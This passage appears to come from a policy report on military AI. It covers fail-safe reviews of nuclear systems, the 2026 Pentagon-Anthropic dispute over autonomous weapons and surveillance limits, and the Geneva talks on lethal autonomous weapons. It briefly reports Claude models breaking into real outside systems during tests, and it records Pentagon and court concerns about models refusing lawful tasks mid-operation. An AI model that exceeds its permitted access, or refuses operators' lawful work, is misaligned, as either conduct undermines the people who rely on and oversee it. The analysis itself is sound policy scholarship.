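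Keeping AI out of early warning would give up the better detection that McGuire expects. States could instead regulate the quality of human control, for instance by requiring that officers can see satellite and radar data separately. No such rule exists. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

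Even the clearest prohibition would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the difference between a system that alerts a crew and one that launches by itself may be a few lines of code or the position of a switch. A state could pass an inspection and change the software the next day. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding agreement against automated launch, written into each country's domestic law, because a state would face greater consequences for breaking a public commitment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They point to the Soviet precedent and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, which would also have the least to lose from breaking a promise.

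The pledges have some value. They are easy to keep, since few leaders want to surrender this power to a computer, and officials can cite them against anyone in their own government who proposes it. But they prohibit what almost no government was planning to do and do little to address the uses already under way.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can reduce some of these dangers on its own. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, called on every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regularly repeated examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick,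 and Congress ordered another in 2021.

Williams argues that the meaning of human control is unclear when AI speeds up events so much that leaders need more AI to keep up. AI also spreads across many systems, including intelligence and cyber operations that no one would classify as nuclear command. Its developers generally know little about nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators know little about advanced AI. Williams thinks reviews may no longer be able to assume, as older ones could, that a system will behave largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately.

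Such a review could look for failures that the pledges do not cover. Reviewers could identify every place where AI affects what a president sees, including those outside the nuclear chain. They could feed false data into a copy of the warning system and record whether and how quickly officers noticed, and whether they had any information that had not passed through the same software. They could also check whether a supplier's update had changed a model's behaviour since the last test.

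The results would have to stay largely secret, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. A thorough American review would therefore do little to reassure Russia or China about American systems, and the public would have to take its conclusions on trust. The review could still make a mistaken launch less likely, which would benefit Russia and China even if they never heard about it. It would also need to be repeated often, because AI models are getting better at hacking so quickly.

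## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons

The American pledge of human control covers only nuclear weapons. Pentagon policy allows conventional weapons to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2026 this led to a public dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

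### From contract to blacklist

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first major AI company to agree to work on classified American military networks, helped by its partners Amazon and the software firm Palantir. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A $200 million contract followed in July.

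In September 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes a memo directing officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model does what people intend.

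On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. A Pentagon official threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would have little reason to demand Claude if it considered the model too dangerous to keep.

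Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth formally found a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

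### The question about a missile attack

A hypothetical question had already soured relations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let the military use Claude to stop missiles flying towards the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, places it in January and describes an intercontinental missile.

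According to the Pentagon, Amodei replied that officials could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic calls this "patently false" and says every contract draft it proposed would have allowed missile defence. No public record shows which account is right.

Missile defence is the hardest case for a ban on autonomy because it leaves so little time for a person to approve each shot. Trump's planned Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole United States, is an extreme example. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. Suppose that the engines burn for 180 seconds, that satellites need 60 seconds to detect and track the missile, and that an interceptor flies at 4 km per second:

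Interceptor's reach = 4 km × (120 − seconds spent on approval)

A slower decision leaves an interceptor less time to fly, which shortens its reach. The area it can cover depends on the square of that reach, so many more interceptors are needed to keep one close enough. The figures are only illustrative.

| Time spent on approval | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed, compared with no delay |
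|---|---|---|
| None | 480 km | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | 1.8 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | 4 times as many |
| 90 seconds | 120 km | 16 times as many |

A mistaken shot may also do less harm in space than near the ground, where automated Patriot batteries killed friendly airmen in 2003. An interceptor fired at a false track in space would probably hit nothing. But a mistaken shot could destroy another country's satellite launcher or test missile, and a nuclear-armed government might take this for the start of an attack. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 shows how closely a harmless launch can resemble a missile.

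If Anthropic's account is right, the two sides disagreed about who would decide borderline cases, not about missile defence itself. For example, a commander may want one system both to shoot down drones approaching a ship, which is much like missile defence, and to attack the trucks that launch them, which is not. The Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception."

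A language model is also unlikely to control an interceptor, because conventional software can calculate an interception faster and more predictably. Claude would be more likely to help with planning or summarise the situation for commanders.

### What American policy requires

The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the central requirement of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", did not change between the 2012 and 2023 versions. The Congressional Research Service explains that the required level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A commander who sends a drone to search a given area for tanks for an hour could meet this standard, even if nobody sees a tank before the drone hits it.

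The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to test weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. The senior reviews before development and before deployment each require approval from three officials, including Michael's office in the first review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need but must tell Congress.

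Some defensive weapons are exempt from these reviews. An operator must supervise them, they may target only objects, not people, and they must be defending places or vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A Patriot battery defending a base qualifies, but a national shield with interceptors in orbit probably does not, because the exemption is for "local defense".

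The directive also excludes cyber operations and any system that is not itself a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that ranks targets for an officer, although the ranking may largely determine what the officer attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should also count as a weapon system if it merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains Trump's order to revise the directive by 3 September 2026. No revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. By law, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

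*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that a revision to the military's doctrine on choosing targets was approved in April. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action (a human in the loop) to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is consistent with the revision, which describes future systems.

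### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's best argument is that its models are not yet reliable enough to control weapons. The evidence that language models are too unreliable for this is fairly strong. Models in the nuclear decision-making benchmark often gave different answers to the same question, and Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic can also reasonably claim to know its product's weaknesses better than its customers do. Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says the two limits concern "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

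A company can normally refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer can buy elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Post that the way to resolve the disagreement was to cancel the contract, and that punishing the company went much further.

One reply is that the Pentagon should handle poor reliability by testing models, rather than have their maker forbid a use. That depends on the testing being good. In an October 2026 review, Congress's auditors surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the guidelines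 had filled three of its ten posts. The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, but its findings give Anthropic some reason to doubt that testing alone would be enough.

The Pentagon's best argument is that military policy should be under democratic control. Voters can replace a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If a supplier could forbid uses that the law allows, it would have some control over that policy, and another supplier might use that power for worse reasons than Amodei's.

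The Pentagon also fears that an AI model could refuse to work in combat. Lawyers can argue about a contract limit after an operation, but a model trained to refuse could do so in the middle of one. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on.

Even without the restrictions, a model could still attack when it should not. Whether that is worse than refusing to fire depends on the situation. During a missile attack, a refusal could allow a city to be destroyed. In a tense standoff with Russia or China in which neither side has fired, a mistaken attack would be worse because it could start a war.

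Critics of both sides want Congress to set the rules. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) quotes a letter arguing that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to protect their rights. MeriTalk lists several bills, including one from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch or to carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a named commander the final say over any use of force by an AI weapon.

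### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
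| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that enforcing a contract limit in good faith did not make Anthropic a saboteur. She also found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its views. The designation rested on a "desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, a phrase quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

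In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

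Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can still use it for their other work.

The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could affect other suppliers, because AI companies generally train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues that under this reading, a law about hostile foreigners could apply to every government contractor. The defence secretary would still have to find a risk to national security in each case.

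Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

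### What other companies accepted

Pentagon officials said in February that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let their technology be used for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work, and that xAI had agreed to the same for classified systems. But OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

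If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like the ones for which it blacklisted Anthropic. But if OpenAI's clause bars only what Pentagon policy already bars, it would still allow any autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's reviews.

In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic also forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions would be broader than the two limits that Anthropic says remained.

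### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The military used Claude during the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to people who spoke to Albergotti. When an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic denies having expressed concern. The reports do not describe what Claude did in the raid. Anthropic says more generally that the military has used its models to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare.

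Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the war with Iran began the day after Trump's order to stop using Claude, and that the Pentagon used Claude to support the war anyway. This weakens the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, although removing it suddenly in wartime would also have had risks. By 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

During the war, a strike in the Iranian city of Minab hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg's account of the strike does not mention AI. No public finding establishes whether AI helped select the target, whether Claude was involved, or whether anyone relied on a machine's output without checking it. The military used Claude elsewhere in the war, but that is not evidence that it used Claude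 for this strike.

Even if AI did suggest the target, neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike as long as a person approved it. Directive 3000.09 would not have covered the software either, unless it was part of a weapon. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent such errors, for example by comparing each target with public maps and alerting an officer to any mismatch.

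## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The rules at issue in the Anthropic dispute apply only to the United States. Since 2014 governments have also discussed international limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and each party chooses which to join. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

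### How the text came about

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which in 2019 agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A conference in 2021 could not agree to start treaty negotiations. In 2023 the parties instead asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to a UN meeting report (2025). This let diplomats work on the content while they still disagreed about whether to have a treaty.

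Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of comments. By November 2024 the text already contained a definition, several prohibitions and a role for human control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The number of states ready to negotiate from this text rose quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 in September 2025. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 by March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), there were 76 by September, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority.

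The group adopted its final, non-binding text by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its last day. The chair made substantial concessions to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch writes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

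### The definition

The September text contains the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon that all the parties have accepted. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The parties may still change this working description.

Before the group adopted the definition, the chair put his reading of it on record, according to a UN transcript. On his reading, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The definition also seems to exclude a weapon that people send against a specific group of targets they have already chosen, such as one particular formation. It does apply if they choose only a category, such as tanks in general, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack.

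The boundary will be hard to draw. At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a drone reportedly picked its own target. Russia could argue that the station's propane tanks were a specific group of targets, while others could reply that the software chose the target.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a specialist in military law, finds a different problem. Earlier drafts counted only "functionally integrated" components, those a weapon needs to work, as part of a weapon system. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third device attack it, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. Sari doubts that anyone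 could always say in advance which combination is the weapon.

On this loose reading, an early-warning radar that sends data to an automated missile-defence battery might count as part of an autonomous weapon. At most, that would require its owner to review whether the whole system was lawful. It would not give the radar any protection from attack or hacking.

### Two tiers, and a dispute about word order

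The first tier of the text prohibits some autonomous weapons, and the second regulates the rest. Both rely on international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions before and during an attack.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the main prohibition in the July 2026 draft applied to weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. That law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the prohibition mostly applies an existing rule to autonomous weapons. The chair had also drafted a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully.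 He removed it on 3 September because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

The second tier allows other autonomous weapons if people keep enough control over them. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that the amount and timing of control depend on the weapon and its surroundings. A person might exercise this control before launch, for instance by limiting where the weapon operates, for how long, and against what types of target. The chair had raised this possibility in questions published in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

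In September the phrase became "control and human judgement". Delegates argued at length about the new word order, according to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel preferred it because "human judgement and control" could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon constantly. Pakistan objected that applying "human" only to judgement might imply that a machine could control itself.

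The underlying disagreement was about what people must still be able to do after launching a weapon. Ireland proposed that they remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. Singapore said this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal required only that someone be able to make the weapon follow a new judgement whenever the law requires one, not that people control it constantly. Pakistan added that a commander could take every care before launch and still be unable to stop a weapon that went wrong.

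Norway and Pakistan have the better argument. A drone that flies for an hour may reach its target area after soldiers have left and civilians have returned, and the operator's decisions before launch cannot account for that. Singapore's example shows only that the rule needs an allowance for weapons that finish an attack in seconds. The adopted text allows direct or indirect human control. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as setting a new legal standard or requiring constant control.

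The practical measures are open to interpretation too. The Red Cross considers limits on targets, time and place a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Israel and Canada regard them as options. Norway praised the chair's wording for making the limits neither mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity helped produce an agreement but leaves commanders without a clear instruction.

### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

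Many warships carry an automatic gun as a last defence against missiles. The American Phalanx, for example, uses radar to find an approaching missile and can open fire without a person's approval. If it engages at 1,500 metres and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the time left is:

1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 seconds

The Phalanx gun probably meets the definition, which depends on whether a weapon can cause loss of life. Its usual target has nobody on board, but it can also bring down a crewed aircraft. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft during an exercise, though both crew members ejected safely.

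The second weapon is a small drone that searches an area for armed people and attacks those it finds. Suppose that its software is right 95 percent of the time about whether a person is a fighter, and that the area is a town with 50 fighters and 950 civilians:

Fighters it would attack: 95% × 50 = 47.5

Civilians it would attack: 5% × 950 = 47.5

Half of its victims would be civilians. On a stretch of front line with 950 fighters and 50 civilians, the same drone would attack about 900 fighters and two or three civilians. The September text would almost certainly make it unlawful to use the drone in the town, but might allow it at the front. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, so the drone would still have to recognise them.

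| | Ship's anti-missile gun | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the definition cover it? | Probably | Yes, unless people have picked out a specific group |
| Is its use prohibited? | No, if the crew can limit where and when it fires | Only where the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects |
| What would the user do to keep control? | Set the directions and types of target, and switch it off when friendly aircraft are near | Limit the area, time and types of target before launch |
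| Under the Red Cross proposals | Allowed against missiles | Banned everywhere |

### What governments want

The Red Cross wants two rules that are not in the September text. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its working paper, the Red Cross says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk serious violations, and warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A tank is always military, whereas a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. After the November conference, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for a ban on weapons that target people.

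Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the November conference to start negotiations on a new instrument. Austria had argued at a September meeting that without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion would not settle the open questions. Panama stressed that someone must be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. Their statements are in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in the transcripts of the expert group and a preparatory meeting.

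About 100 countries favoured binding rules in November, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. Campaigners count 130, probably because they include countries that have supported the idea elsewhere. More countries support a treaty in principle than support a particular procedure. France could accept a negotiating mandate but was ready to settle for less, and Switzerland was open to combining binding and non-binding rules.

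Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and regards human control as one way of complying with it rather than as a legal rule in itself.

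The United States prefers national guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, but it praised the September definition and asked for more meeting days, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armed forces apply the law. Such exchanges could make dangerous practices more visible, but they could also go on for years without any state making a commitment.

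China supports developing rules within the convention, by consensus. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. Among other conditions, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once launched and able to change its own behaviour by learning. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China.

India wants the group to continue its discussions and warns against stigmatising new technology. It argues that states face different security threats, and proposes that they report on how they apply the principles agreed so far.

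Ukraine has conflicting interests in limiting autonomous weapons. It needs software that can finish an attack under jamming, and it has tested drones that select their own targets, so strict limits would hurt it more than they would hurt most supporters of a treaty. But Russian drones that hunt people threaten Ukrainian civilians and soldiers. A ban would help Ukraine only if Russia obeyed it, so Kyiv has little reason to accept one during the war. This is an inference from how Ukraine fights, not its government's stated policy.

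### Votes and voluntary declarations

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there have supported work on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

| Vote | For | Against | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | For |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | For |
| Disarmament committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | Against |
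| Disarmament committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Against |

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution asked the CCW parties to finish the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text went further and called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and nine states abstained, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. The size of the majority has changed little. The change in the American vote matters more, because the United States had supported the first two resolutions.

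Governments have also made voluntary declarations on military AI, which are broader than the Geneva text and easier to sign. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that more than 50 states have endorsed, though Russia and China have not. Signatories promise to test military AI thoroughly, train its users, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that before other states signed.

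A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, and neither the United States nor China did. These voluntary texts lost the support of major powers as they became more specific, even though such texts are supposed to attract states that reject treaties.

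### The November decision

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of the year. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. (Yeni Şafak, relying on a Swiss broadcaster, gives the word as "develop", perhaps translating from French.) The expert group will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and may propose a binding protocol.

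Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". She said the way to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. The mandate does go further than the previous one, because the group must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start, while the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument.

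Critics saw the mandate as another delay. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner for international law, told AP that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years." The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Reuters attributed the weak outcome partly to Russia's opposition. It also quoted a diplomat from a country that wants new laws, who called the outcome "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse".

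The critics are right that the main obstacle remains, since the states that refused to negotiate can also refuse to make the result binding. Türkiye said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. But a failed conference could have ended that work, and the parties still have an agreed text to build on. The most likely result by 2028 is a more detailed document that is still not binding, unless the United States or Russia changes its position.

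### Is existing law enough?

Everyone at the Geneva talks accepts that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Those who think it is sufficient point out that it has covered new weapons before without a treaty for each one. They also worry that detailed rules would become outdated or would forbid weapons that are more accurate than soldiers. The worry about forbidding accurate weapons is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles, but less so for a drone that must decide whether a person is surrendering.

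Existing law is weak because it does not specify how much a commander must know about an attack that a machine will select later. One government may allow a drone to search for an hour and another for only ten minutes, and both can claim to obey the same law. The September text does not settle this either, because it sets no maximum area or duration. New rules would therefore add most if they set numerical limits or banned a whole class of weapons, as the Red Cross proposes for those that target people. A treaty that only repeated the present text would add little beyond a duty to follow it.

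### Could anyone check?

As with automated nuclear launch, verification is difficult because an owner can change the software before and after an inspection. Türkiye has also said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

Sampling would work well against forbidden hardware. If 10 percent of a state's drones contained a banned part and inspectors examined 50 drones at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

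1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 percent

Against forbidden software the chance could be close to zero.

Forbidden software is harder to remove from wreckage. If 10 percent of the drones launched in a war used such software and the other side recovered 20 readable computers, it would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.9²⁰). The computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia was readable, but armed forces can encrypt the software or have it erase itself. Each side will also doubt evidence that its enemy collected. Wreckage becomes available only after an attack, so it can help to punish violations but cannot reassure a government in a crisis before fighting starts.

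A treaty can be useful without verification. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and states have largely obeyed it, partly because they gain little by cheating. Autonomous weapons offer a much larger advantage, especially when communications are jammed, so a treaty on them would need stronger checks or have to leave out the most tempting uses. States could also limit more observable features, such as a drone's range or warhead size, although those limits would affect remotely piloted drones too.

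### A treaty without the great powers

Campaigners often cite landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. In both cases, talks under the CCW produced too little for supporters of a ban, who negotiated treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. The landmine treaty still had a large effect. Most of the world's states joined, trade in the mines nearly ended, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013.

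Casualties later rose again as wars spread, and Russia has used huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. The treaties worked best where armies could do without the weapon, but they were weakest when a state faced a dangerous neighbour that had kept it.

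A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage companies in member states from making them and make it harder for armed groups to buy them, although commercial drone parts would be harder to control than mines. Those effects would matter for civilians, but the treaty would do much less to prevent a war between great powers, because the states most likely to fight one would be outside the treaty.

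### Whether consensus can work

Consensus is hard to reach even when nearly everyone agrees, because one objection can block a decision. If each of the 128 parties had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be only 28 percent (0.99¹²⁸). In Geneva, some objections are also predictable, because several military powers have openly said they do not want binding rules.

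The convention has nevertheless produced new protocols by consensus, including those on blinding lasers in 1995 and unexploded munitions in 2003. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross cites the laser ban as proof that states can act before a weapon spreads. But no army depended on blinding lasers, whereas armed forces already use autonomous missile defences and are testing drones that select their own targets. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is closer to the laser precedent than a limit on all autonomous weapons, though the war in Ukraine is making even that ban harder for states to accept.

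A protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, so Russia or the United States could allow one to be adopted and not join. Their resistance suggests that they expect a protocol to affect them anyway, by creating a standard that allies, courts and suppliers would use to judge them.

Supporters could try to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention any party can propose a new protocol, and that a negotiating conference follows if a majority, at least 65 parties, agrees. Seventy parties say they support negotiations. Some of them might not want to proceed without consensus, since South Africa, Japan and others value the presence of the major military powers. The conference might also adopt its decisions by consensus, as is customary under the convention, and the same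 dispute would return. Supporters could then write a separate treaty, as happened with landmines.

### Protecting civilians and preventing escalation

Most of the September text is about protecting people during a war. It does less to stop a war from starting or spreading, because the law it relies on does not forbid an attack just because it is politically dangerous. For example, an autonomous drone attack on the Russian warning radar at Armavir could easily have complied, since the radar was a fixed military target that a drone could have hit with little risk to civilians. The Red Cross proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would not have changed this, because military radars are among its examples of such targets.

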